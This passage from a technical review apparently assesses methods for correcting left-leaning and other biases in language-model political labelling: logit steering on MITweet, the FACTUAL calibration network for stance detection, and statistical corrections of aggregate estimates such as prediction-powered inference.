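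Their macro-F1 is about twice the rule's 25.2, which is better evidence that they learned something from the tweets. If a rule ignores the text, and annotators use a label for a share π of the tweets while the rule uses it for a share q, the F1 for that label is about 2πq / (π + q). The average over the three labels is highest when q equals π for each label, and it is then

(π_L + π_C + π_R) / 3 = 1/3

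So no rule that uses only the facet can be expected to score much above 33.3. The steered models score 15 and 17.5 points above 33.3.

However, the probes may have detected the topic rather than the position. On Ethical Pursuit, most tweets about abortion are Left and most tweets about mass shootings are Right. On Diplomatic Strategy, most tweets about Ukraine are Left and most about the Mexican border are Right. A rule that gives the most common label for each combination of facet and topic would have an accuracy of 66.8 percent, almost the same as steered Llama, and a macro-F1 of about 36. These figures are too high because the rule's labels come from the same tweets it is scored on, which matters most for small groups.

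Recognizing topics could explain part of the macro-F1 gain too. On Social Development, always answering Left gives a macro-F1 of 27.7. Answering Right on tweets about the attack on the Capitol and Left on all others raises it to 41.8, although accuracy falls slightly. To check whether the probes learned more than topics, researchers could score them within each topic.

### The five facets with published scores

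Xia and colleagues report Llama-3's scores on five facets before and after steering. They describe the gains as 20 to 30 points, but their table shows 11 to 30. The next table adds the macro-F1 of the fixed rule and of two trained models.

| Facet | Zero-shot | Steered | Commonest label | BERTweet with indicators | BICo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Right | 7.3 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 35.0 | 41.2 |
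| Military Force | 14.0 | 42.0 | 25.4 | 48.4 | 47.3 |
| State Structure | 34.4 | 54.4 | 21.2 | 27.6 | 45.2 |
| Church-State Relations | 32.4 | 50.4 | 21.8 | 49.9 | 35.6 |
| Diplomatic Strategy | 48.4 | 59.4 | 20.8 | 57.0 | 62.4 |

The largest gain, 30 points on Personal Right, is the least impressive because answering Right to every tweet would provide 24 of those points. On Military Force, the same rule would provide 11 of the 28 points gained. On both facets, the probes may have learned MITweet's unusual definitions instead of removing a political lean. If the overall scores are averages across facets, these two account for 36 percent of Llama's total gain in macro-F1.

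Steered Llama beats BICo only on State Structure and Church-State Relations, which have 291 and 68 labels, and trails on the three facets with at least 1,500 labels each. BERTweet's standard deviation on Church-State Relations was 6 points even with indicator words. A fifth of that facet's labels includes only about three or four Center labels and four Right labels, so a macro-F1 of 50.4 there may not hold up on new tweets.

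The steered scores are probably also less precise than they look. All five gains are whole numbers of points, even where the scores have two decimal places, as in the rise from 34.39 to 54.39 on State Structure. This would almost never happen by chance. Xia and colleagues may have rounded the gains and then added them to the zero-shot scores.

### How s and g behaved

To see what the two probes do, Xia and colleagues sorted tweets by the annotators' label and the model's original answer, then compared the values of s and g.

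| Annotators' label | Model's original answer | Direction s | Strength g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Positive | Low |
| Right | Left | Most positive | Low |
| Center | Left | Positive | About 0.32 on average |
| Left or Right | Center | Strong shift | About 0 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that s corrects the direction while g detects tweets that belong in the center. The pattern fits this description, but the training would produce much of it anyway, because the loss rewards a high s on Right tweets that the model labeled Left and a high g on Center tweets. If the analysis included training tweets, it may show only that the probes fitted them. They also present g's independence from the left-right direction as a finding, but the equations guarantee that g does not affect the gap between Left and Right.

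Even for tweets that the model had correctly labeled Left, s was positive, so the correction pushed them to the right as well. Xia and colleagues interpret this push as a counterweight to the collapse. A fixed correction would also push every tweet in the same direction, so part of s seems to be the same for every tweet. Another part varies, since s was higher for Right tweets.

The effect of g was probably small. A value of 0.32 raises Center's score relative to each of the other labels by (μ + ½) × 0.32, or between 0.16 and 0.48. This multiplies Center's odds by at most 1.6, which would not overcome a strong preference for Left. Since a positive s also raises Center relative to Left, s may account for most of the correction even on Center tweets. Xia and colleagues don't report the value of μ, so the exact contributions of g and s are unknown.

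The last row of the table is harder to interpret because Left tweets that the model labeled Center need a negative s, while Right tweets need a positive one, so a strong shift for the whole group doesn't show that the probes moved each tweet to the correct side.

### Comparisons that could explain the gain

Several simpler methods, including a fixed correction, could use the same labels and the same frozen model, but Xia and colleagues tested none of them.

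| Method | What the correction uses | Numbers to learn for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | The same change for every text | 2 |
| Scaling and shifting the scores | The three label scores | 4 |
| Nearest average | The hidden state | Three averages of 4,096 numbers |
| Plain linear probe | The hidden state | 8,194 |
| Logit steering | The hidden state and the label scores | 8,195 |

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, proposed the scaling method. They take one label as the reference and express the others as log-odds against it, which are the differences between the scores. For each of the other labels, they learn

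new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b

A fixed correction has w = 1 and can only move the cut-off. A negative w reverses the model's ranking, which is useful if the model has the labels backwards, as it might on Personal Right. On a set of film reviews with five possible ratings, this reversal helped raise Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 25 to 44 percent. To learn w and b, the method has the model label some of the prompt's examples, using the rest as demonstrations. It learns only four numbers for three labels, so it is much less likely than logit steering to overfit 14 labelled examples.

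The nearest-average method does not use the label scores. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024), which proposed the method, argues that there is no reason to expect the readout's weights for words such as "positive" and "negative" to separate the texts well. The method averages the final hidden states of each label's example texts, then gives a new text the label whose average is closest. With 16 labeled texts per label, it improved macro-F1 by roughly 20 percent over the strongest alternative, across ten datasets and six models, including Llama 3 8B. The alternatives included contextual, domain-context and batch calibration.

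This result makes a plain classifier on the hidden state a serious alternative to logit steering. Such a classifier also seems suitable for political text, since the linear probes that Hu and colleagues trained on Llama 3 8B did well from the middle layers onward.

Comparing these methods on the same MITweet labels would show where the 20 points come from. If a plain probe did as well as logit steering, the model's label scores would be unnecessary, and logit steering would be an ordinary trained classifier. Logit steering would have to clearly outperform both the probe and a fixed shift to show that correcting the scores for each text is worthwhile.

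Xia and colleagues also announce a comparison with activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states instead of its final scores, but the paper doesn't report any results from it. They argue that activation steering can damage a model's other abilities. Zhang found some support for this in a task where models had to rewrite political statements neutrally. Pushing the hidden states to the right often made the text less fluent. Logit steering avoids this problem because it changes only three scores and leaves the model itself unchanged. It also learns from the labels which way to push the scores, which is useful because the correct direction seems to vary between models.

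The general idea also applies outside politics. *PALC* uses a frozen model's hidden states to learn corrections to the scores of the whole vocabulary, so that the model's answers fit human preferences. A single setting controls the strength of the correction. These methods need access to the hidden states, so researchers can use them on open models such as Llama and Qwen but not on commercial models that return only text.

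### New topics

A correction is most useful if it works on topics for which nobody has labeled any tweets. Xia and colleagues didn't test this, and models trained on MITweet in the usual way do badly on such topics. Liu and colleagues trained BERTweet, and later BICo, on some topics and tested them on others. The table compares their scores with those from always predicting a facet's most common label. All scores are pooled across labels.

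| Test topics | Model or rule | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol attack and George Floyd | Commonest label | 71.4 | 45.0 |
| | BERTweet with indicators | 70.20 | 52.41 |
| | BICo | 72.43 | 54.76 |
| Black Lives Matter and democracy | Commonest label | 83.6 | 58.0 |
| | BERTweet with indicators | 80.64 | 58.89 |
| | BICo | 83.31 | 61.04 |

On new topics, BERTweet was less accurate than the fixed rule, and BICo was about as accurate as the rule. Both models had higher macro-F1 scores than the rule, but by only 1 to 3 points on the second pair of topics. Adding labeled tweets from the new topics helped only a little. With 40 per topic, BERTweet's macro-F1 on the first pair was still below 58.

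New facets are even harder. In Chatterjee and Bauer's test on left-out facets, RoBERTa's overall macro-F1 fell from 50.7 to 27.5. Probes on a large language model might transfer better, because the model was trained on far more political text. But if the probes rely on recognizing topics, they will fail in the same way, and a correction learned from tweets about abortion could shift tweets about a new issue toward the wrong label.

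### Fitting one annotator's views

The equations would make it possible to fit a model to one annotator's views, which is the use Xia and colleagues have in mind. Each annotator could train a pair of probes on a few of their own labels, and storing the probes would take only a few thousand numbers per person.

MITweet's majority labels can't show whether this works, and the individual annotators' labels would also be a poor test. The annotators trained together, so their labels reflect the shared definitions more than their personal views. There would also be too few labels from each annotator. If the 56 annotators divided the work evenly, each labeled about 900 tweets, and only three or four of those in the final dataset were about church and state.

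A better test would use texts labeled by people whose politics were known to differ and who had not had such training. For each person, the researcher would train the probes on some of that person's labels and test them on other texts, counting only texts that people had labeled differently. The method would succeed if these probes predicted the person's labels better than probes trained on someone else's labels did.

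Probes that fit one person's labels would reproduce that person's idea of the center, which would differ between a conservative and a progressive. A good fit would therefore not mean that the model had become less biased. A researcher who wants to measure how many tweets lean left would still have to decide whose labels to use.

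## Training a second model to correct the first

Li and colleagues designed a correction for stance detection called FACTUAL (Counterfactual Augmented Calibration Network). A second, much smaller model takes the first model's answer and reasoning and gives a corrected label. FACTUAL needs only the text the first model returns, so it also works with commercial models, whereas logit steering requires access to a model's hidden states. On tweets from SemEval-2016, a standard stance dataset, FACTUAL raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 73.32 to 76.16. But the second model learns from human labels, so some of the improvement may come from those labels rather than from removing a bias.

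### Tone and target

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70b on three datasets. SemEval-2016 has 4,870 tweets about Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change. P-Stance has 21,574 tweets for or against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders or Trump, and VAST has 18,545 texts on many topics.

Both models tended to confuse tone with stance. One tweet in P-Stance mocks the Democrats' "stupid attacks" on Trump. The model labeled it as against Trump because of the insulting language, although the annotators had marked it as supporting him.

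The errors also varied with the target, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' preferences about particular people and topics. In one example, a tweet calls pro-choice advocates hypocrites if they circumcise their babies. The model treated its author as pro-choice and labeled the tweet "for" legal abortion, while the annotators had labeled it "against". A misreading would produce the same answer, so this one error is weak evidence of a preference.

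Tone is a poor guide to stance on SemEval-2016. Even among the positive tweets, more are against their target than for it.

| Tone of the tweet | For | Neither | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Negative | 21% | 25% | 55% |

### The two bias scores

Li and colleagues measure both problems with RStd, the spread of a model's recalls, averaged over tones or targets:

sentiment bias = [RStd(positive texts) + RStd(neutral texts) + RStd(negative texts)] / 3

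target bias = average of RStd(texts about target t) over all targets t

Given a plain description of the task, GPT-3.5 had an RStd on SemEval-2016 of 29.4 for positive tweets, 25.2 for neutral ones and 26.8 for negative ones. Its sentiment bias, the average of the three, was 27.1.

A model can have a low RStd and still label texts badly. Of the five SemEval targets with published figures, GPT-3.5 had its lowest RStd on atheism, at 5.8, because it recognized all the stances about equally badly. Its F1 there was only 25.2, by far its worst.

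A high RStd doesn't always mean bias. P-Stance has only two labels, so RStd is half the gap between their recalls, and GPT-3.5's score of 33.8 on positive tweets means a gap of about 68 points between "for" and "against". Some of that gap would probably exist without any bias, because a cheerful tweet against Trump may be sarcastic or may praise a rival, which makes its stance harder to recognize. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues dealt with this problem better by comparing how closely the models' labels and the annotators' labels followed tone. The models' labels followed it more closely.

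RStd has no direction, so neither score measures a lean to the left or right. On P-Stance, GPT-3.5's RStd was 0.5 for Biden, 4.8 for Sanders and 10.9 for Trump. Its errors were therefore most one-sided on Trump, but the score doesn't show whether the model mostly missed support for him or criticism of him.

Changing only the name in a sentence is a cleaner test of target preference. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* did this with 1,319 politicians and 450 sentences. As a remedy, it replaced the real names with plausible fictional ones, which made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. Replacing names is much simpler than training a second model, but it can't correct errors caused by tone. It could also remove information that stance detection needs, such as a politician's party.

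### Telling the model to ignore its bias

Li and colleagues first tried adding a warning to the prompt. In one version they told the model that a text's sentiment doesn't always match its stance, and in another they told it to leave out its own attitude toward the target. The table shows the relevant bias score without and with each warning.

| Model and dataset | Sentiment bias, plain | With warning | Target bias, plain | With warning |
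|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SemEval-2016 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| GPT-3.5, P-Stance | 23.7 | 23.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5, VAST | 28.7 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama-2, SemEval-2016 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama-2, P-Stance | 23.4 | 24.9 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-2, VAST | 16.9 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

The warning about sentiment made the score worse in four of the six tests. The warning about targets improved it in five, but never by more than 3 points.

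Adding four worked examples to the prompt had larger effects, but their direction depended on the model. On SemEval-2016, the examples reduced target bias from 22.6 to 13.5 for GPT-3.5 but increased it from 17.6 to 27.6 for Llama-2.

### How the second model works

In FACTUAL, the language model receives the prompt with worked examples and returns a stance and a short explanation. RoBERTa then takes the original text, the stance and the explanation, and outputs a probability for each possible stance. Li and colleagues train RoBERTa on human-labeled texts, using the same cross-entropy loss as logit steering, and leave the language model unchanged.

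They present this as a more flexible form of dividing by a label prior. They describe a model's observed label probabilities as the product of an unbiased part and a bias that differs from text to text, and say the second model learns to remove that bias.

The second model could easily learn shortcuts from a small training set. On SemEval-2016, for example, "against" is the most common label for every target except climate change. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 rewrite the training texts in two ways.

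The first kind of rewrite keeps the stance but changes the wording, the emotion and the name of the target. One tweet defends Trump by insulting an activist who had called his supporters racist. Its rewrite calmly describes "the 45th President" as a decent person. Both texts support Trump, so the second model learns that an angry tone doesn't decide the label.

In the second kind, GPT-3.5 reverses the tweet's stance while changing as few words as possible. The rewritten tweet agrees with the activist, so it is against Trump. This teaches the second model to detect the few words that determine the stance.

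The full training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(y | original) − Σ log p(y | same stance) + Σ log p(y | reversed stance)

where y is always the label of the original text. The plus sign in the last term means that training lowers the probability of the old label on a reversed text, without specifying the new one. This is convenient for neutral texts, which have no obvious opposite. But the last term has no lower limit. Reducing the old label's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, so reversed texts could dominate the training. An earlier version of the paper gave both kinds of rewrite a weight of 0.1, while the published formula has no weights.

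Three researchers checked 500 rewritten samples and judged that GPT-3.5 had followed the instructions in 91 percent of the rewrites meant to keep the stance and 89 percent of those meant to reverse it.

### Results

The next table shows the results for GPT-3.5. In SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, the training and test texts are about the same targets, and F1 is the average of the scores for the "for" and "against" classes only. In VAST, the test topics don't appear in the training texts, and the average also includes the neutral class.

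| Dataset and method | F1 | Sentiment bias | Target bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016, plain prompt | 61.02 | 27.13 | 22.64 |
| SemEval-2016, worked examples | 73.32 | 18.08 | 13.47 |
| SemEval-2016, FACTUAL without rewrites | 70.39 | 12.92 | 11.83 |
| SemEval-2016, FACTUAL | 76.16 | 11.31 | 7.74 |
| P-Stance, plain prompt | 81.62 | 23.72 | 5.43 |
| P-Stance, worked examples | 80.88 | 22.75 | 6.61 |
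| P-Stance, FACTUAL without rewrites | 83.92 | 18.00 | 4.38 |
| P-Stance, FACTUAL | 84.20 | 16.00 | 3.38 |
| VAST, plain prompt | 50.21 | 28.70 | 28.44 |
| VAST, worked examples | 70.14 | 16.32 | 18.40 |
| VAST, FACTUAL without rewrites | 77.50 | 17.27 | 12.04 |
| VAST, FACTUAL | 79.98 | 13.25 | 7.03 |

FACTUAL scored best in every column. On SemEval-2016, however, most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from the worked examples, which added 12 points of F1, while the second model added 3 more. The second model helped Llama-2 more, raising its F1 on SemEval-2016 from 67.96 to 73.82 and reducing its target bias from 27.56 to 5.52.

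The reduction in bias on VAST is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Two tables list GPT-3.5's target bias with worked examples as 8.40 rather than 18.40. If 8.40 is correct, FACTUAL's 7.03 is only a small improvement. For Llama-2 with the plain prompt, sentiment bias on VAST is 23.87 in one table and 16.87 in another. The lower figure is probably right because the scores for each tone average 16.87. In that case, FACTUAL increased the bias to 19.89.

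Without the rewritten texts, FACTUAL had an F1 of 70.39 on SemEval-2016, lower than the 73.32 for GPT-3.5's own answers. The whole loss came from climate change, where F1 fell from 78.35 to 62.93. Only 26 of the 564 climate tweets are against the target, so the second model had very few examples of that stance. The average F1 on the other four targets was about the same as GPT-3.5's.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of omitting each kind of rewrite. On SemEval-2016 with GPT-3.5, omitting the reversed texts lowered F1 by 4.5 points, while omitting the other kind lowered it by 2.1 but increased both kinds of bias more. They conclude that reversed texts mainly improve accuracy and that the others mainly reduce bias. On VAST, however, using only one kind raised GPT-3.5's sentiment bias from 17.27 to 22.25 or 26.48, depending on the kind, while using both lowered it to 13.25. The paper's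 P-Stance table for this experiment repeats the SemEval figures, so it provides no further evidence.

### Targets missing from the training data

A correction often has to work on people and topics that have no labeled texts. To test this on SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, Li and colleagues trained on all targets but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each target. The table shows the average F1, again with GPT-3.5 as the first model.

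| Dataset | RoBERTa alone | GPT-3.5, worked examples | FACTUAL without rewrites | FACTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 33.37 | 71.54 | 61.39 | 72.52 |
| P-Stance | 71.97 | 82.15 | 79.11 | 83.76 |
| VAST | 73.18 | 70.14 | 77.50 | 79.98 |

Without the rewritten texts, the second model made GPT-3.5's labels worse by 10 points on SemEval-2016 and 3 on P-Stance. It had presumably learned to correct GPT-3.5's errors on the training targets and applied those corrections where they didn't fit. About three quarters of the drop on P-Stance came from the Trump target, where F1 fell from 82.24 to 75.26. For that test, the second model had trained only on tweets about Biden and Sanders. It may have learned to label praise for Democrats as "for", which is usually wrong when the target is Trump.

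The rewritten texts raised F1 on Trump to 85.08. They weaken such shortcuts by using similar words for opposite stances and different words for the same stance. Even so, FACTUAL beat GPT-3.5's own answers by only 1.0 point on SemEval-2016 and 1.6 on P-Stance. The gain on VAST was nearly 10 points, probably because its training texts cover many topics, which gave the second model less opportunity to learn patterns specific to a few targets. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7b came within about a point of FACTUAL on familiar SemEval targets but scored only 52.79 on new ones.

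### Calibration or a new classifier

*Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a research agenda for the field, describes FACTUAL as a post-hoc adjustment of the language model's stances. That is its purpose, but the training doesn't require the second model, RoBERTa, to estimate a bias. RoBERTa receives the full text and learns to predict the human label, so its prediction may depend only partly on the first model's answer, or not at all.

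On some datasets, RoBERTa performs well even without GPT-3.5's stance and explanation. Trained alone, it scored 82.18 on familiar P-Stance targets, higher than GPT-3.5 with worked examples, and it also beat GPT-3.5 on VAST. Much of FACTUAL's advantage on these two datasets could therefore come from ordinary supervised learning. GPT-3.5's stance and explanation matter much more on SemEval-2016, where adding them raised RoBERTa's score on familiar targets from 58.71 to 70.39, before any rewritten texts were used.

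Li and colleagues tested FACTUAL without the rewritten texts and, separately, without the second model, but they didn't test RoBERTa trained on the original and rewritten texts without GPT-3.5's stance or explanation. If RoBERTa trained this way did as well as FACTUAL, the first model's answers would be unnecessary.

FACTUAL seems best described as a supervised classifier with a language model's opinion as an extra input. That description would fit even better under left prediction collapse. If a model answered "Left" to every tweet, its answers would carry no information, and the second model would have to rely on the text and the explanation. Rewriting tweets could provide more examples of rare labels, such as Right on MITweet's Church-State Relations facet, but the rewriting model would have to follow MITweet's definitions. If it used the everyday meanings of Left and Right on the Military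 Force facet, it would turn a pacifist tweet into a militarist one and wrongly treat the result as Right.

### Newer models and other languages

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are several generations old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how large the errors of current models are. In *Debiasing Large Language Models in Thai Political Stance Detection via Counterfactual Calibration*, Sermsri and Panboonyuen (2025) adapted the method to Thai and tested somewhat newer models. They collected 90 tweets about each of three politicians, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, Thaksin Shinawatra and Pita Limjaroenrat, with equal numbers for each stance and tone. Their rewrites of the tweets replace one politician's name with another's and keep the tone.

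| Method | F1 | Sentiment bias | Spread of recalls | Score on new politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4, told to avoid bias | 71.9 | 18.3 | 12.6 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3, step-by-step reasoning | 68.1 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 59.7 |
| Thai version of FACTUAL | 73.5 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 65.2 |

GPT-4 had a substantial sentiment bias too, and the warning again helped much less than the second model. But with only 270 tweets, chance could easily explain the 2.7-point difference in F1 between GPT-4 and the corrected labels. Sermsri and Panboonyuen also don't say which language model they corrected or how they divided the tweets between training and testing.

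One of their examples is also puzzling. They change a tweet praising Pita into one praising Thaksin and describe the result as a shift from support to neutral. That description is correct if the target is still Pita, whom the new tweet doesn't mention, but wrong if the target is now Thaksin.

*Logical Data Augmentation for Debiased Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Cheng, Hao and Shi, 2026) combines a similar calibration network with background information from Wikipedia and reports better results than earlier methods on new targets. This information might help with tweets like the one about "stupid attacks", whose stance is much clearer to a reader who knows which side each politician is on.

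## Correcting the totals instead of the single labels

A researcher who wants to know what share of tweets leans left, or whether one party's tweets lean further left than another's, can adjust the totals for the model's errors without correcting every label. Several methods use a sample of hand-labeled texts to estimate how often the model makes each kind of error. They don't improve the labels of individual texts, so they don't help a platform that has to decide about single posts.

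### Working back from the error rates

The oldest approach uses two error rates. With only two classes, Left and everything else, let r be the share of Left texts that the model labels Left, and f the share of other texts that it also labels Left. Then

observed share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a model labels 95 percent of Left texts and 80 percent of other texts as Left. If 40 percent of the texts are Left, the model labels 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 86 percent of them Left. The formula recovers the true share: (0.86 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.40.

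The formula's weakness is the division by 0.15, which turns an error of one percentage point in the observed share into an error of 6.7 points in the estimate. An observed share of 79 percent would give an estimate of −6.7 percent, which is impossible.

Errors in r and f grow in the same way. If a researcher estimates them from 200 random hand-labeled texts, 80 of them Left, the corrected share of Left texts has a 95 percent margin of error of about 31 points. Counting the Left texts among those 200 gives a margin of 6.8 points. The correction would need more than 4,000 hand labels to match that.

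Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) note in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that the plain average of the hand labels is very hard to improve on when the sample comes from the collection under study. The error-rate formula is more useful when the hand-labeled texts have a different mix of labels than the collection, for example because the researcher chose equal numbers of left and right texts. The average of the hand labels then doesn't show the collection's mix, but r and f may still apply to the collection.

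For three labels, the error rates form a matrix. These are the rates from the earlier invented example of 100 tweets:

| | True Left | True Center | True Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Left | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Labeled Center | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Labeled Right | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Multiplying this matrix by the true shares of 50, 20 and 30 percent gives the predicted shares of 81, 10 and 9 percent. Multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse matrix recovers the true shares. But if the model had labeled one more tweet Center instead of Left, the estimated true shares would change to 43, 27 and 30 percent.

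Under complete collapse, every column of the matrix is 1, 0, 0, so the matrix has no inverse. Any mix of true labels would produce 100 percent Left, so the model's labels can't be used to estimate the true shares. In the two-class formula, r and f are both 1 and the denominator is zero. The denominator is also zero whenever r equals f, as with a model that answers Left to a random 90 percent of texts.

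Rare labels cause a different problem, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use a language model to estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks a given rule. When violations are rare, false positives make up a large share of the positive labels even if f is small. On MITweet's Personal Right facet, where only 171 of 3,516 labels are Left, an f of 5 percent would add about 167 false Left labels and nearly double the apparent share. Dobi and colleagues apply the error-rate correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share or the model's bias is large enough to look like a real trend.

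### Measuring the error in the total

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who proposed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's labels for a large collection and a small hand-labeled sample that the model has labeled too. Counting Left as 1 and anything else as 0, the estimate is

estimate = average model label in the collection − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

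Suppose the model labels 86 percent of the collection Left. In a sample of 200 texts, it labels 170 Left and the annotators label 78 Left, a gap of 46 points. The estimate is 86 − 46 = 40 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / n + variance of model labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labeled texts and N the number of other texts. When N is very large, only the first term matters, so the interval is narrow if the model and the annotators usually agree.

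In large samples, the confidence interval contains the true share at the stated rate, however inaccurate the model is. This guarantee assumes that the hand-labeled texts come from the same distribution as the rest, which random selection ensures. It also assumes that nobody used the hand-labeled texts to build the classifier, because tuning a prompt on them would make the model's errors look smaller than they are on the other texts.

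Hand-labeling convenient texts instead of random ones can badly bias the estimate. Suppose the researcher labels only tweets with an obvious leaning. Of these, 40 percent are Left, and the model mislabels only 50 percent of the rest as Left. The measured gap is then 28 points instead of 46, and the corrected Left share is 58 percent instead of 40.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that a valid interval can still be wider than one from the hand labels alone. It multiplies the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 uses only the hand labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The next table compares the margins of error for the strongly leaning model and a much better one, which assigns the Left label to 90 percent of Left texts and 10 percent of others. Both calculations assume 200 random hand labels, a true share of 40 percent and a very large collection.

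| Method | Strongly leaning model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±31 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.4 | ±4.4 |
| The same with the best weight | ±6.6 | ±4.1 |

The weighted method makes 200 hand labels as informative as about 540 with the better model, but only about 209 with the leaning model. Under complete collapse, the model labels every text 1. The weighted method still produces an estimate in that case, unlike the error-rate formula, but the model adds no information, so the estimate is just the share of Left among the hand labels.

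### Regressions on the labels

Many studies compare groups, such as parties or years, and a strong lean toward Left makes real differences between them look small. If 30 percent of one party's tweets and 50 percent of another's are Left, the leaning model labels 84.5 and 87.5 percent Left, respectively, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 3. The classic remedy, which *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes in a study of news and party manifestos, is to divide the estimated effect by the fraction of the true effect that remains. Dividing 3 by 0.15 recovers the 20-point gap, but it also multiplies random error by nearly 7.

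Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, corrects regressions without assuming constant error rates. The researcher needs model labels for all texts, the variables for the regression, and hand labels for a random sample. An auxiliary model then learns to predict the hand label from the model's label and the other variables. To keep this model from predicting texts it has already learned from, the researcher splits the collection into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Every text then gets a corrected value:

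corrected value = g + (R / p) × (human label − g)

where g is the auxiliary model's prediction, R is 1 for hand-labeled texts and 0 for the rest, and p is the probability that the researcher selected the text for hand-labeling.

Suppose g is 0.7 for one kind of text and the researcher hand-labels 1 percent of the collection. Texts without a hand label keep the value 0.7. A hand-labeled text gets 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 30.7 if it is Left and 0.7 − 100 × 0.7 = −69.3 if it isn't. These values are meaningless for single texts, but their average is 0.40 if 40 percent of such texts are really Left. The researcher uses the values in the regression in place of labels.

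The estimated coefficients converge on the true ones, with valid confidence intervals, even if the language model is badly biased and the auxiliary model is wrong. The researcher only has to know p, the probability that a text is chosen for hand-labeling, for every text and keep it above zero. This probability can differ between texts. For example, a researcher could hand-label a random 10 percent of the texts that a left-leaning model labels Right and a random 1 percent of those it labels Left. The guarantee is lost if the researcher chooses texts by judgment instead of at random, because p is then unknown.

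### Results on political and similar texts

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to left-right labelling. The researchers had GPT-4o label 2,000 news articles as left, center or right and estimated the shares of left and right articles. They aimed for intervals that contain the true share 90 percent of the time. When they used the model's labels alone, the interval for left articles contained the true share only 2 percent of the time. The interval for right articles reached 90 percent, even though the model agreed only moderately with the annotators. Its errors there presumably canceled out, as in Kotte's hate-speech test.

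Gligorić and colleagues' own method, confidence-driven inference, asks the model how likely its label is to be correct and sends more of the doubtful texts to human annotators. It also weights the model's labels as *PPI++* does. Matching the precision it reached with 500 hand labels would take 30 percent more hand labels for left articles and 64 percent more for right ones if hand labels were used alone. When texts were selected at random and the model's labels were not weighted, the gains were 21 and 61 percent. With confidence-driven inference, about 750 hand labels estimated the share of left articles as precisely as 1,000 hand labels alone.

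Their test on climate headlines shows why good agreement with annotators isn't enough for a regression. GPT-4o agreed with annotators better on the headlines than on news articles. Yet with GPT-4o's labels, headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" appeared more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, while with the human labels they appeared less likely to.

The correction helps much less when the model is inaccurate. Egami and colleagues estimated label shares in 17 datasets with 100 hand labels each. On a three-label news task, the language model was only 40 percent accurate. Its uncorrected shares were off by 10.6 points, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true share 4 percent of the time. The correction removed the bias, but its typical error was 4.5 points, hardly better than the 4.7 points from hand labels alone. On misinformation, where the model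 was 78 percent accurate, the correction's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from hand labels alone.

Later comparisons differ on whether the model's labels are worth including. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, ran regressions on four datasets with labels from models such as DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning gave more accurate estimates than hand labels alone, but they became unstable below 200 hand labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually the more accurate of the two, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than hand labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

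Baumann and colleagues got less favorable results using 25 to 1,000 hand labels on their 37 tasks, which include ideology in tweets, news and British manifestos. Without a correction, combining human and model labels produced a false finding in 30 to 38 percent of the cases with no real difference. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 hand labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 hand labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20 percent.

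The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A corrected estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still too imprecise to be statistically significant. That doesn't explain why hand labels alone did better. A well-chosen weight should keep the model's labels from making the estimate worse, but this is guaranteed only for large samples, and 25 or even 100 hand labels may be too few to choose the weight well.

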